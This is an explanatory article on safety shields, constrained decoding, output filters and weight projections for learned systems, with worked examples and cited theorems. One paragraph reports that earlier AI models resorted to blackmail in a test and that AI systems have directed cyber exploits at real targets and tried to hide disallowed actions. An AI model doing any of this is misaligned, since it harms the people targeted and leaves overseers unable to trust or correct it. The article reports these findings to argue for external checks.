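# Projecting learned behaviour onto a permitted set: action shields, constrained decoding, output filters and weight projections

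## What does it mean to project learned behaviour onto a permitted set?

A system that learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error is not guaranteed to follow a rule. One remedy is to add a fixed step that checks each of the system's proposals against a permitted set. The designer defines this set, which may contain actions, sentences or changes to a neural network. The step leaves a proposal unchanged if it is in the set and otherwise replaces it with a member of the set, usually the nearest one. This mapping is called a projection, and each change it makes to a proposal is called an intervention.

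The proposals come from a policy, the rule a system uses to choose what to do in a given situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning is one way to set the weights. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a delivery drone as its example. The drone's state is its cell on a map, and its actions are the four compass directions. When it chooses "north", a south-west wind sometimes carries it north-east. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count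 for less.

A language model fits the same description fairly well. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network gives every token a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards, to teach it new tasks and safe behaviour.

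### Three meanings of "nearest"

When a proposal is a list of numbers, distance has its school meaning. For a proposal $a$ and a permitted set $C$, the projection is

$$\Pi_C(a) = \arg\min_{c \in C} \|a - c\|^2,$$

the member of $C$ at the least squared distance from $a$. Suppose a drone's policy outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second east and 4 north, and a wall ahead limits the northward part to 1. The nearest permitted velocity is 3 east and 1 north, at a squared distance of 9. Hovering on the spot would be safe too, but it lies at a squared distance of 25 and throws away the eastward motion, which broke no rule.

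In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "action projection" for the nearest-action method and use "action replacement" when a fallback controller's action or a random safe action is substituted. Both methods leave permitted proposals unchanged, so both are projections in the broad sense. Both can also turn many proposals into the same action. With the wall ahead, 3 east and 2 north becomes 3 east and 1 north, and so does 3 east and 9 north. This is called action aliasing, and a learner that observes only the outcome cannot tell the two proposals apart.

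Any proposal has exactly one nearest permitted point if the permitted set is closed and convex, where convex means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its members. If the set has a hole in it, there may be several nearest points. For example, a drone flying straight at a pillar is as close to passing on the left as on the right, so the designer needs a way to break the tie. Other tasks have no sensible measure of distance, and it's hard to say, for instance, whether "brake" is nearer to "turn left" or to "sound the horn". Krasowski and colleagues note this difficulty for discrete lists of actions.

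Sentences raise the same problem. But a language model does assign a probability to every possible output, so the designer can project the whole probability distribution. The usual measure of how far a distribution $q$ has moved from an original $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

This is the average, over outputs drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under $q$ than under $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when an output is possible under $q$ but impossible under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters because, with $p$ and $q$ swapped, every distribution confined to the permitted set would be infinitely far from a model that gives forbidden outputs any probability, so none would be nearest.

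In the general definition, which *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (2026) sets out, the information projection of $p$ onto a set of distributions is the member with the least KL divergence from $p$. For a hard rule about outputs, the candidates are all the distributions that give zero probability to everything outside $C$. The winner turns out to be the most obvious one. Cross out the forbidden outputs and scale up the rest until they sum to one:

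$$g(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(C)} \ \text{ for } y \in C, \qquad g(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $p(C)$ is the total probability that the model already gave to permitted outputs, and $g$ is simply $p$ conditioned on the rule. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Take any rival $q$ that stays inside $C$. On $C$ the original probability $p(y)$ equals $p(C)\,g(y)$, so

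$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{y \in C} q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(C)\,g(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g) - \ln p(C).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $g$. So $g$ is the nearest distribution, and $-\ln p(C)$ is the smallest divergence from $p$ that any distribution wholly inside the permitted set can have. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) takes the underlying theorem from work by Csiszár and Shields in 2004 and cites a 1975 paper by Csiszár for infinite sets of outputs.

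If 90% of the model's probability already lies on permitted outputs, the KL divergence of $g$ from the model's distribution is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats. If only 1% does, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Kim and colleagues show that drawing complete outputs from the model until one satisfies the rule, and keeping that one, yields exactly $g$. This takes $1/p(C)$ draws on average, about 1.1 in the first case and 100 in the second, and the divergence in nats is the natural logarithm of that number.

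Conditioning also preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs. In Kim and colleagues' example, a model assigns the sentence "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa" in place of "South America". If both sentences are permitted, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning.

The KL divergence of the projected behaviour from the original, in nats, measures how far behaviour has moved, not how much worse it has become. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, connects the two through Pinsker's inequality. For any score between 0 and 1, projection can change the expected score by at most the square root of half the divergence. At 0.105 nats the limit is 0.23. At 4.6 nats it is above 1, which gives no information because the score cannot change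 by more than 1 anyway. For plain conditioning, a direct count gives a tighter limit of $1 - p(C)$, where $p(C)$ is the probability that the original behaviour falls in the permitted set. This limit is 0.10 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The score can rise or fall, and if the forbidden 99% in the second case consisted of wrong answers, projection would be a large improvement.

Projecting onto the nearest permitted point and onto the nearest permitted distribution can give different results for the same rule. Suppose a delivery van's policy picks a whole-number speed from 1 to 100 km/h, all equally likely, and the limit is 80. Clamping, which replaces each illegal speed with the nearest legal one, raises the probability of driving at exactly 80 to 21% and leaves every lower speed at 1%. Conditioning on the limit instead raises each legal speed from 1% to 1.25%. Clamping ends up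 0.64 nats from the original policy and conditioning only 0.22, because clamping minimises the change to each proposed speed, while conditioning minimises the change to the overall distribution. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same build-up at the edge of the permitted set for continuous actions. At least for discrete actions, conditioning corresponds to what they call action masking, in which the agent draws only from the permitted actions, with their probabilities rescaled.

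The remaining form, linear projection, acts on long vectors inside a neural network. These can be the weights, the updates that training makes to them, or the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. Researchers look for a few directions in the vector space that seem to carry some behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. They make these directions the columns of a matrix $U$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a vector by $P = UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part in the subspace spanned by those directions, while multiplying by $I - UU^{\top}$ removes that part.

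Suppose a toy network has two weights, a protected direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a training update of $(5, 0)$. The dot product of the update and $u$ is $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, so the part of the update along $u$ is $3u = (1.8, 2.4)$ and the remainder is $(3.2, -2.4)$. To protect $u$, the designer applies only the remainder. This changes the second weight, which the original update left alone, because the part subtracted from the update includes 2.4 in that weight.

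The remainder is also the closest update to the original that doesn't move along $u$, so this is a special case of the least-squares projection. Because a subspace is infinitely thin, an ordinary update almost never lies exactly inside it, and the projection changes practically every training step. A safety check on a competent driver, by contrast, might not intervene for hours. The permitted set here also consists of vectors rather than behaviours, so whether a model that stays within it keeps behaving safely has to be tested by experiment.

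### Where engineers apply it

An action shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, sits between a policy and the machine it controls. If a learned cruise control would accelerate when the car in front is too close, the shield brakes gently instead. To do this reliably, it has to check beyond the next moment, because an action is safe only if it leaves a safe action available afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the actions that are safe from those that a verification procedure can prove safe, which are usually fewer. A perfect shield would close that gap by blocking every unsafe action and never changing a safe one.

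Constrained decoding works on tokens. Suppose a phone app turns "lunch with Ana on Friday at one" into a calendar entry, and the calendar accepts only JSON, a text format with named fields and strict punctuation. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. As Le explains, this is conditioning applied to a single step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds up the negative logarithm of the permitted probability at each step and calls the total a "projection tax". For twenty steps with 90% of the probability permitted at each, the total is about 2.1 nats. Conditioning token by token does not always produce the same distribution as conditioning the finished text.

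An output filter is a classifier or rule that checks a model's finished reply or tool call (an instruction to other software, such as "send this email") and either lets it through or blocks it. For example, if a shop's chatbot drafts an answer that includes another customer's card number, the filter blocks the answer and the customer sees a standard apology. If the program instead drew new drafts until one passed, the result would be the conditioned distribution $g$. With a fixed apology, all the blocked probability moves to one message, much as the probability of the van's illegal speeds all moved to 80.

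Weight projection acts earlier, during fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own support tickets may find that the training weakens the model's refusals. To prevent this, it can remove the part of each weight update in directions thought to carry safety behaviour, or keep only the part in permitted directions. Researchers also project activations while a model is running. Both operations change the computation that produces the proposals, whereas a shield, a constrained decoder or an output filter acts on proposals the network has already made.

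### Projection and penalty

The main alternative is to penalise bad behaviour in training and hope that the policy learns to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, this means subtracting points from the reward, which lets the policy trade the rule off against other goals. Suppose a drone gains 10 points by taking a short cut over a crowded square and loses 100 whenever it passes too close to somebody, which happens on 5% of crossings. The expected loss is only 5 points, less than the gain, so a policy that maximises reward takes the short cut. With a penalty of 300, the short cut would lose points on average, but the designer would need to know these figures beforehand to set the penalty. Krasowski and colleagues list several problems with this approach. A badly specified reward may leave a loophole, an agent may learn to act safely while ignoring its task, and even a correct reward gives no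 assurance about situations that training never covered.

Language models have a more basic limit. The softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can make a forbidden output rare but can never eliminate it. That may be good enough for a lapse in tone but may well not be for something dangerous, because a failure that occurs once in a million replies occurs about ten times a day in a service that sends ten million replies a day.

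Penalties have the advantage of not requiring a model of the environment, because the agent learns from experience what gets punished. A projection offers a guarantee only if someone has described the permitted set correctly and, for a physical machine, only if the model behind the safety check covers everything the machine and its surroundings can do. A penalty also changes what the policy tends to propose, while a shield added to a finished policy changes only what gets carried out. If someone switches the shield off, the old behaviour returns at once. Designers can combine the two methods.

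Developers enforce rules from outside a model because good behaviour it learned in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, on ethical dilemmas resembling those of a test in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail. Misbehaviour fell on the test but not on separate audits. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that teaching a model the reasons behind good conduct, partly by having it advise users on their own dilemmas, improved its behaviour in very different situations. As long as developers can't be sure in advance which training will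 carry over, there is a case for a check that doesn't depend on training.

Whether such a check is worth having depends on three things that can't be determined from the definitions. The first is how much useful capability the projection removes along with the forbidden behaviour, since $-\ln p(C)$ measures only the size of the change. The second is what happens when a policy keeps learning while its behaviour is being projected. It might learn to exploit gaps in the permitted set, or come to rely on being corrected and never learn to manage without it. The third is how the projected system behaves off-distribution, in conditions unlike those of the policy's training or the projection's design, since any permitted set reflects the conditions its designer had in mind.

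## How does an action shield choose a safe action, and what must hold for it to work?

A shield that checks only the next moment can approve an action that makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. At 30 metres away, the car won't hit the wall within the next second, but no action can prevent the crash. At 50 metres, it can still stop in time if it brakes soon.

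A state is recoverable if some way of acting from then on keeps the system safe, whatever the surroundings do. Control engineers work with sets of such states. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it offers at least one action that is certain to keep the next state in the set. For the car, the combinations of speed and distance in which the distance is at least the stopping distance form such a set, because full braking always keeps the car inside it. Nearly all the work of designing a shield goes into finding a controlled invariant set that contains no unsafe state. The shield then allows an action if the next state is certain to stay in the set, and blocks it otherwise. A system that starts inside the set never runs out of safe actions.

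### Solving a game for the safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the set automatically in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, for tasks that a designer can describe with finitely many states and actions. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller learns when to open and close the inflow valve to save energy. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

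The designer starts by writing the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

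In words, if the valve is open now and closed one step later, it must also be closed two and three steps later. A matching formula covers opening. Software turns these formulas into an automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states. The automaton tracks how much longer the valve must stay as it is, and enters an error state after a violation. This translation works only for safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety rule, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will never deliver it.

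The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment might do. In the tank's abstraction, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater, whose energy use the controller has to learn about. It must include every event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

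The software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round an imaginary opponent decides what happens to the water level, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if play ever reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. Begin with the set of states that break the rule. Add every state from which the opponent can force play into that set, whatever the controller does. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The states that remain outside are the winning region $W$, which is the largest controlled invariant set that respects the rule. In each game state $g$, after the observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

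$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

The shield's thresholds for the tank, 93 and 4 litres, weren't written into the rule, but they are easy to check by hand. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99 at most, but one at 94 could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds of outflow, which can drain up to 3 litres, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

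Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with its abstraction, the action would create a risk of breaking the rule and no later behaviour could remove that risk. The real environment may be less dangerous than the abstraction allows. Even if the tank's inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, the shield plans for 2, so it sometimes blocks a harmless opening.

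The same calculation supports two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it works with any policy, including one that has finished training. In the simplest version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

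### Allowing some risk

A shield built on a worst-case game blocks every action with any chance of ending in disaster, however small. For a drone in gusty wind, that may rule out every useful action. Probabilistic shields use a model that includes the probability of each outcome. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

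$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest achievable probability of disaster over the remaining $h-1$ steps. The formula therefore assumes the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold.

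Suppose the threshold is 5%. The drone's lowest achievable crash risk is 1% from open air and 30% from a narrow alley. Flying north leads to open air with probability 0.9 and to the alley with probability 0.1, so its risk is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.30$, or 3.9%, and the shield allows it. Flying east leads to the alley with probability 0.2 and otherwise to open air, so its risk is 6.8%, and the shield blocks it.

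If the wind picks up until every action's risk exceeds 5%, no action counts as safe. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then permits only the action with the lowest risk, or several if they tie. A shield can instead use a fixed fallback, such as braking or landing. In either case, it can no longer enforce the 5% threshold.

The horizon $h$ matters because small risks add up. A drone with a 0.1% chance of crashing each minute has a 76% chance of crashing within a day, so almost no action would pass over an unlimited horizon. Designers therefore choose a finite horizon, such as the mission length or battery life.

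Even with a fixed horizon, a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose each shortcut carries an 8% risk of a crash and the limit for the mission is 10%. The shield allows the first shortcut, because careful flying afterwards would keep the total at 8%. It keeps no record of the risk already taken, so it allows the next shortcut for the same reason. After four shortcuts, the chance of a crash is 28%.

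*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. In a version of the paper's example, a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room. Each room offers one action that wrecks the robot and one that doesn't, and the permitted probability of a wreck is 50%. A policy that takes the destructive action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always wrecks the robot. When the policy is about to take the destructive action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. Allowing the action in both rooms can raise the total risk to 100%, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The paper proposes shields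 that settle such choices in advance, using logged histories of states and actions. These shields keep to the limit, though a permissive one can require a very large log.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get round the problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by giving the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent must commit to a budget for each possible next state, and the shield checks that the expected value of these budgets doesn't exceed the current one. In the example, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under their model, every policy that passes this check is safe and every safe policy can pass it. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem because the shield now gets information about the room that the robot does not enter.

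### Projecting continuous actions

A shield can't list every possible steering angle or motor torque. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives torque as an example of a quantity that needs a limit at every step, since exceeding the limit even once can permanently damage a robot. The survey cites a 2018 method by Dalal and colleagues that projects each proposed action to meet such limits. The shield replaces the proposed action $u$ with the safe action $u'$ that minimises $\|u' - u\|^2$.

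Control engineers often express "safe" with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive inside the set they want to protect and negative outside it. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied the idea to adaptive cruise control in a 2014 paper, which *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites. Suppose that the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u'$, where $f$ describes the motion without any control and $g$ the effect of the action. The condition, in the form that *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) uses, is then

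$$\nabla h(x)^{\top} f(x) + \nabla h(x)^{\top} g(x)\,u' + \gamma(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The first two terms add up to the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\gamma$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the limit on how fast $h$ may fall becomes stricter as $h$ approaches zero, and at zero $h$ may not fall at all.

For the car, a suitable $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $d - v^2/10$. With $\gamma(h) = h$, the condition limits the acceleration to at most $5(h/v - 1)$. At 20 metres per second and 100 metres from the wall, the limit is 10 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car can manage, so the shield has no effect. At 50 metres the limit is −2.5, which is moderate braking, and at 40 metres it is −5, which is maximum braking. If the barrier function depended only on distance, it would not account for speed, and the car could be going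 too fast to stop before the wall.

In any given state, the barrier condition is linear in the action. It has the form $a^{\top}u' + b \ge 0$, where the vector $a$ and the number $b$ depend only on the state. This makes it possible to solve the projection with pen and paper. If the proposal $u$ already satisfies the condition, then $u' = u$. If not, $a^{\top}u + b$ is negative, and any safe $u'$ must satisfy

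$$a^{\top}(u' - u) \ge -(a^{\top}u + b).$$

The left side can't be larger than $\|a\|\,\|u' - u\|$, so the correction has a length of at least $-(a^{\top}u + b)/\|a\|$. A correction in the direction of $a$ achieves exactly this length, and no other direction does. Both cases fit into one formula:

$$u' = u + \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-(a^{\top}u + b)}{\|a\|^2}\right) a.$$

Suppose the first coordinate of the action may be at most 2 and the policy proposes $(3, 1)$. The limit corresponds to $a = (-1, 0)$ and $b = 2$, so $a^{\top}u + b = -1$ and $\|a\|^2 = 1$. The formula adds $(-1, 0)$ and gives $(2, 1)$. If instead the coordinates may sum to at most 3, then $a = (-1, -1)$ and $b = 3$, and the same proposal becomes $(2.5, 0.5)$. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives an equivalent formula from the standard optimality conditions for constrained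 problems. With several constraints, the shield usually has to run a solver for quadratic programs, which minimise a squared distance under linear constraints.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, point out that a suitable barrier function is often hard to find, particularly when obstacles move, and that it usually excludes many safe states. Their shield computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach over a short period, under any available action and any disturbance within stated bounds. If this set overlaps an obstacle, the shield identifies which actions could lead there and projects the proposed action onto the remaining ones. The remaining actions may form separate regions, and the solver must then also choose between them.

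### Backup controllers and the choice of substitute

Kochdumper and colleagues' calculation covers only a limited period, 0.8 seconds in their road traffic tests. A backup controller that performs a simple, verified manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt in the current lane, can extend the guarantee indefinitely. The shield accepts a proposal only if the backup could still bring the machine to a safe stop afterwards. If a later proposal fails this test, the shield carries out the manoeuvre it verified one step earlier. It therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, even though nobody has computed the full set of recoverable states.

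Designers can choose among masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, where the limit on acceleration is −2.5, and the policy on its own would hold its speed. Projection makes the car brake at exactly 2.5. Replacement with an emergency stop makes it brake at 5. Masking limits the policy's options to braking at 2.5 or more before it chooses an action, and the policy then selects the exact rate.

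Masking leaves the decision to the policy, but it requires a description of the whole safe set, which Kochdumper and colleagues say is often hard to compute for continuous actions. Replacement needs the least computation because it requires only a check on one proposal and one verified substitute, but the substitute may differ so much from the proposal that the agent can't complete its task. Projection makes the smallest change but has to solve an optimisation problem to find it. Its corrected actions also lie on the edge of the permitted set, so they have no margin for a small error in the model, while the emergency stop has some.

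### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs are about a model, a written rule and a stream of sensor readings, and any of these can be wrong.

If the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, the car needs 200 metres to stop instead of 40. A shield that uses the dry-road figure will approve speeds at which the car can't stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction explicitly counts the game as won if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the shield isn't designed to handle what happens next. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded the motions of a real model racing car and set the disturbance bounds so that the model covered the recordings. That protects against ordinary errors in the model, but not against ice if all the recordings come from dry ground.

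The rule can be incomplete even when the model is accurate. Suppose a warehouse robot's rule is that it must not touch shelves, walls or people. Parking in front of a fire exit doesn't break this rule, so the shield will allow it.

A shield can also approve an unsafe action if its sensor data is wrong. If a camera system classifies a parked lorry as open road, the shield may allow the vehicle to accelerate towards it. A shield can handle small errors by checking every position consistent with the reading, but misclassification is harder to handle. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled examples to estimate a range for how often a perception system makes each kind of mistake. The shield uses these ranges and the readings so far to track a conservative set of beliefs about the true state, and allows an action only if it meets a minimum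 probability of safety. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and depends on the true error rates lying within the estimated ranges.

The projection may also have no solution. Suppose a car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more to avoid the vehicle ahead, and at 2 or less to avoid being hit from behind. No action satisfies both. The limits of a machine's motors and brakes can cause the same problem. For systems with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that identify in advance a region where the filter will always have a solution. Even when a solution exists, it can be unhelpful. In simulations in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, barrier-function filters made a system settle at unwanted resting points near obstacles.

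The shield must also finish its calculation in time. On the model racing car, Kochdumper and colleagues' projection took 0.14 seconds on average. The car's commanded speed was at most half a metre per second, so it moved no more than about 7 centimetres in that time. A road car at 20 metres per second would travel 2.8 metres. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed time for the calculation, predicting every state the machine could be in at the end of it, and checking safety from all of them. If the calculation isn't finished by then, the machine continues with its last verified plan or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

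### Building shields from data

Most of these methods start from a hand-written model. Estimating the model from experience instead introduces statistical error. Suppose an agent has tried an action 100 times without an accident. The simplest estimate of the accident rate is zero, but a true rate of 3% would still produce no accidents in 100 trials about one time in twenty. With 10,000 trials, a true rate of 0.03% would produce no accidents about as often.

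Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore estimate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in that range. With high confidence, the shield is safe in the real environment, and it becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. In their experiments, a shield built on single best estimates could break the safety limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses tasks in which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield may be cautious at first, and it is updated as the agent learns and the estimates improve. However, an agent behind a strict shield collects no data on the actions that the shield blocks.

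A shield may look safe on the data used to build it purely by chance. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore use one batch of data to propose a larger safe set and an independent batch to test it. They deploy the new set only if it passes. Their method needs a small safe set to start from and assumes that transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the state and action. They tested it on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs had no unsafe steps. With the shield, all 30 runs had no unsafe steps for each of two learning algorithms. This is good evidence that the shield works on this task, but weaker evidence for the theoretical guarantee,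 because the experiments treated the confidence margin as a tuning parameter instead of using the value from the theorem.

### Computing cost

For shields with discrete states, most of the computation happens before the agent starts. The build times that Alshiekh and colleagues report are all about two seconds or less, and Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates all the risks once and stores them for use during training. The difficulty is the number of states, since a model with ten features that take ten values each has ten billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly because designers can drop features that don't affect safety, but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software represents every state individually, which they acknowledge restricts it to small problems.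 *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a task into connected parts so that computers can work on them in parallel.

Dividing a continuous task into a grid also makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hashimoto and colleagues used 200 positions and 30 velocities for MountainCar, which gives 6,000 grid points. A drone moving in three dimensions has three position variables and three velocity variables, so a grid with only 30 values for each would have 729 million points.

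Projection avoids the grid but requires computation at every step, and the time this takes depends heavily on the shape of the safe set. Kochdumper and colleagues' projection took only 0.004 seconds on average for a simulated drone whose safe region was convex. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) notes that the time a standard solver needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of control inputs, and replaces the solver with an explicit formula. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, extend this approach to filters that need more than one formula. They divide the states into regions, each with its own formula, and the controller switches formulas only when the system enters another region.

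## What does an agent lose by acting and learning behind a shield?

A perfect shield blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent that trains behind such a shield and keeps it afterwards can, in the long run, earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. Researchers had often assumed that a shield improves safety but reduces performance. An unsafe policy might earn more, as a drone might by cutting across a crowded square, but the designer chose to give up that extra reward when writing the rule.

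### Why a perfect shield costs nothing

The theorem defines safety as zero probability of ever reaching a failure state. In state $s$, the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those certain to keep the system inside the largest controlled invariant set, and $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the shield lets through when the agent proposes $a$.

The proof compares two tasks. In one, the agent may propose anything and the shield corrects it. In the other there is no shield, but the agent may choose only safe actions. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of discounted reward that the agent can collect from state $s$. In the shielded task it satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the next reward and everything after it:

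$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. In the restricted task, the equation is

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

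As $a$ ranges over all proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe actions, so both equations take the maximum over the same options. Each equation has only one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1, so the two tasks have the same $V$.

Suppose four actions are worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points, and only the first is unsafe. A perfect shield replaces it with one of the others. The agent can then get at most 8, the value of the best safe action. If an overcautious shield also blocks the second action, the most the agent can get drops to 5. If it blocks the third action instead, the agent can still get 8. So the argument holds even for an imperfect shield, as long as the shield allows at least one of the best safe policies.

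The result also holds for near-optimal policies. If a policy's total reward behind the shield is within some margin of the best possible, then the policy and shield together come within the same margin of the best safe policy. The theorem does not cover a policy whose owner later removes the shield.

The shielded task is also an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on such tasks will converge on this one. This requires that the environment, rewards and shield stay the same over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in a safe state. The algorithm's other conditions for convergence, such as trying each action often enough, must also hold behind the shield. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes.

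Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small, simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. They built two shields around a learned fallback policy. The first used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action if the car could stop within 100 steps. For comparison, they trained one agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, ending each episode at the first violation, and another with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations.

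Over five training runs per task, the car behind the simulating shield never broke the rule. The shield that relied on the network's estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either unshielded method. Both shielded agents ended with rewards at least as high as the others'. On the circle task, the agent behind the simulating shield also learned faster and earned clearly more reward than plain SAC, plausibly because the shield prevented fast driving that would have ended at the wall.

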